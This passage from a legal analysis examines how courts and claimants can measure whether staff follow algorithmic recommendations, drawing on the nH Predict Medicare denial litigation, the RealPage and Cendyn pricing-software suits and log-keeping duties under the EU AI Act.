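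The same memorandum says that coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies. This could influence denials even if no doctor looks at the estimate. Suppose a coordinator would normally review a patient on day 21, but schedules the review for day 15 because the tool predicts a 16-day stay. She doubts that the patient still qualifies and refers the case to a doctor, who ends coverage on day 17. The doctor may have read the whole file and reached her own view, but without the estimate the coordinator would not have referred the case before day 21.

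Whether that influence would help the patients' case depends on the legal test, which is unusually narrow here. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions on care, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. It might have kept it even if it used a tool that changed many outcomes, provided the tool only moved review dates. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling contains no finding about how anyone used nH Predict.

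UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of document production to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in deciding the named patients' claims. The court refused in September 2025, as Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March settled what the company must hand over and required only "some threshold showing of relevance". UnitedHealth argued that one request rested on a false premise, because nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. The judge replied that the parties could argue about that later, whereas an Austrian or German claimant would have had to win that argument before getting the documents.

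| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | The court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies and training | Documents on skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Documents on types of facility where naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict |
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals, who built it, and whether they meant it to supplant doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
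| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Records and members of the company's AI review board, and documents on government investigations | Internal investigations into its other algorithms |
| People involved | Names and contact details of those who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients | The same details for the whole proposed class |

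The refusal to order disclosure of the source code barely hinders the patients in proving adherence, because counting overrides requires only the tool's outputs and the decisions that followed.

The court's refusal to order documents about other facilities may hurt the patients more. The judge wanted documents from before July 2019, when naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth, because a change in practice could be circumstantial evidence. She cited an October 2024 US Senate staff report, according to which UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, so the rise could come from stricter reviewers rather than the algorithm. Documents about rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth manages care without nH Predict, would have helped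 separate the two explanations. If denials rose just as sharply there, the tool was probably not the cause. The court excluded these documents because the patients gave no evidence of why facilities without the tool could be relevant. An economist's statement that these facilities formed a comparison group might have provided that evidence.

The case is still far from a finding on adherence. In May 2026 the court gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. In August the parties were arguing over a late defence based on regulators' approval of insurance rates, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The patients also argue that everyone in the class overpaid for insurance because the company didn't provide the review it had promised. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota,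 set a deadline of 14 September 2026 for the patients' expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### A reversal rate is not an override rate

The best-known number in the nH Predict case comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. That is a *reversal rate*, the share of challenged decisions that a later reviewer changes, although many posts and articles call it the tool's error rate. A reversal rate doesn't measure how often UnitedHealth's own staff departed from the tool.

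An override happens before the organisation issues its decision. If a medical director keeps paying for a patient whom nH Predict expected to go home, there is no denial to appeal. Suppose two insurers each have 1,000 patients who want to stay beyond the predicted date. Doctors at the first insurer keep paying for 600 and refuse 400, while doctors at the second keep paying for 10 and refuse 990. At each insurer, ten refused patients appeal and nine win. Both insurers have an appeal reversal rate of 90%, but the first has an override rate of 60% and the second 1%.

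The 90% is also a poor estimate of how many denials were wrong. The Hospitalist reports the allegation that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that were the share of denials appealed, then out of 100,000 denials, patients would have challenged 200 and won about 180. The share of all denials that were wrong would be 0.18% if every unchallenged denial was correct, and 90% if unchallenged denials were wrong as often as challenged ones. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would put the true figure below 90%, but frail patients with strong cases may be too weak to appeal.

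A high reversal rate is not unique to nH Predict. Potter notes that patients appealed about 12% of all Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it pays the few claims that reach the last stages of appeal to keep them out of court. If they are right, some reversals reflect its legal strategy rather than the merits of the original denial.

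If managers changed nothing after learning that reviewers reversed nine in ten challenged denials, a court might infer that accuracy wasn't their main concern. Such a high reversal rate could also justify having independent doctors review a random sample of unchallenged denials.

### Acceptance rates in the pricing software suits

In American antitrust cases, lawyers argue openly about adherence rates, which they call acceptance rates. Renters and hotel guests have sued companies whose software recommends prices to competing landlords or hotels, arguing that competitors who follow the same software are fixing prices. Prices rarely match a recommendation to the dollar by accident, but competitors facing the same market might well have chosen similar prices without the software, so the problem of baseline agreement remains.

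Renters suing RealPage, the best-known supplier of rental pricing software, alleged that landlords accepted 80% to 90% of its recommendations. RealPage answered in 2024 that acceptance rates varied widely and were much lower than that. Such a dispute can be partly about what counts as acceptance. Suppose a landlord receives 100 recommended rents and charges exactly the recommended rent for 45 flats, within 5% of it for another 40, and something quite different for the last 15. The acceptance rate is 45% if only exact matches count and 85% if near matches count too. A landlord who always charges 2% less than the software recommends has an acceptance rate of 0% under the first definition, even though the software may determine every rent.

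A court should ask each side what margin its adherence figure allows between the recommended and final rent, whether the figure covers renewals as well as new leases, and whether it counts prices that the software accepted automatically. For prices, measuring how much the final price changes when the recommendation changes is more informative. If a $100 rise in the recommendation raises the rent by $95 on average, a low rate of exact matches is weak evidence that the software has little influence.

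Courts have differed on how much it matters that landlords are free to reject the recommended prices. In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee allowed the renters' main claim against RealPage to proceed. He relied heavily on the allegation that each landlord gave RealPage confidential data knowing that its competitors did the same. But he declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, so the renters would have to show that it harmed competition. In December 2024, a federal judge in Seattle let a similar suit against Yardi, another supplier, proceed on the theory that the arrangement was automatically illegal. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission had argued in that case that an agreement among competitors on starting prices can be illegal even if each may depart from them.

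Plaintiffs in the hotel suits cited an acceptance rate of about 90% for software now owned by Cendyn, but they lost. In September 2024, a federal court in New Jersey dismissed a suit over casino hotels in Atlantic City. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a suit over Las Vegas hotels. By then the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels had an agreement with one another, and the court held that the hotels' software licences, which left each hotel free to set its own prices, did not restrain trade.

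The legal question was whether competitors had agreed to restrain competition, so these outcomes don't mean that a 90% adherence rate was too low. A hotel can follow good advice nine times in ten without having agreed anything with its competitors. Under a test of decisiveness like the one in SCHUFA, the same rate could count heavily even if the contract left the hotel free to refuse the advice.

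The main parties began to settle before any trial had tested the RealPage figures. In 2025 a group of landlords agreed to pay renters more than $140 million, and that November the Justice Department proposed a settlement restricting RealPage's use of competitors' confidential data. Settlements don't resolve which side's acceptance rate is correct, so neither figure should be cited as established fact in another case.

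### From a preservation letter to a sample

A claimant should first write to the organisation asking it to preserve its records, because routine deletion can destroy a log within months. In the hypothetical benefits office, a refused applicant would ask it to keep the log for her case and all others decided in the same period. Her letter would also cover the versions of the software and its cut-offs, the screens that caseworkers saw, the manuals, and the performance reports on staff. The software supplier may hold part of the log, so it should get the letter too.

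The next step is to request the fields that an organisation should log for each case, with a key explaining every code. Based on the nH Predict order, the request could also cover training material, incentives, the reasons for buying the tool, the savings that managers expected, and the minutes of whoever oversaw it. Instructions and incentives can't establish the adherence rate, but they may explain it, and they are often easier to obtain than other people's files.

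If an organisation objects that producing everything would cost too much, the claimant can offer to accept a sample. The sample must be random, because an organisation that picks the cases itself can pick the ones with the best notes. It must also come from a complete list of adverse recommendations. A list of refusals would leave out every case in which a caseworker overrode the software to help someone, so if every refusal on it had followed an adverse recommendation, adherence in the sample would be 100% whatever the true rate.

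The 300 patients in the nH Predict order are enough for a useful estimate if the parties choose them at random. If none of their cases departed from the prediction, the rule of three would put the true departure rate below about 1%. The limit for doctors would be somewhat higher, since each of the 122 medical directors would account for two or three cases on average. The order provides only names and contact details, so the patients' lawyers need to get the dates and outcomes from other records.

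The expert then has to test the other side's explanations. UnitedHealth could most obviously argue that patients tend to recover at about the time a good model predicts, so doctors would have ended coverage on similar dates anyway. In that case, coverage would often end near the predicted day, but there would be no sharp peak on the day itself. A peak would point to the prediction or to the review dates that coordinators set with its help.

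UnitedHealth states that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in May 2023 when deciding whether to authorise care in advance, which allows another test. If denials of advance requests fell abruptly that month while denials during ongoing stays did not, the tool had probably influenced the advance decisions. If nothing changed, the company's position becomes more credible, at least for advance requests. An expert would have to check that no new Medicare rule or staffing change took effect at the same time.

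### Duties to keep logs and what follows from missing ones

EU law will eventually make it harder for an organisation to say it has no log. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use such systems. Other laws can require longer retention, and data protection law can limit it.

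The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A claimant refused in December 2026 therefore can't rely on them. Under the Act as enacted, a system already on the market by the start date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

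The six-month minimum is also short. The Austrian claimant asked for his data almost two years after the mail-order company's query, so a log kept for only six months would have been deleted about 18 months before his first email. And because the automatic log records what the system did, it may contain the score and the time but not the caseworker's decision. Without that decision, nobody can calculate an adherence rate from the log.

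Article 86 of the Act may help claimants more. It gives a person affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, even if the decision wasn't solely automated. A claimant could therefore ask about the algorithm's role without first proving that it was decisive. Because the right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, it will presumably have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

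When records are missing, a court should first ask why. The organisation may never have created them, may have deleted them on a normal schedule, or may have destroyed them after learning of the dispute. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) covers lost electronic records that a party should have preserved for litigation and that nobody can restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. The date of the preservation letter can help show whether the party knew of the dispute when the records were lost.

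Even without such a presumption, the surviving records can set limits on the true override rate. Suppose the benefits office made 300 adverse recommendations. It has records for 240 of them, with 12 overrides, and has lost the other 60. The override rate in the surviving records is 5%. If none of the lost cases was an override, the true rate was 4%, and if all of them were, it was 24%. The office therefore followed at least 76% of its adverse recommendations.

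A claimant can then argue about where in that range the true rate lies. If the 60 cases were lost because one server failed, they probably resemble the rest, and the rate was close to 5%. If they all came from the team that refused her claim, the remaining cases are a poor guide to how that team worked. The office can rebut either argument with other evidence, such as payment records, emails to supervisors or caseworkers' testimony. If it could have produced this evidence and chose not to, a court has better grounds to draw an inference against it than the lost log alone would give.
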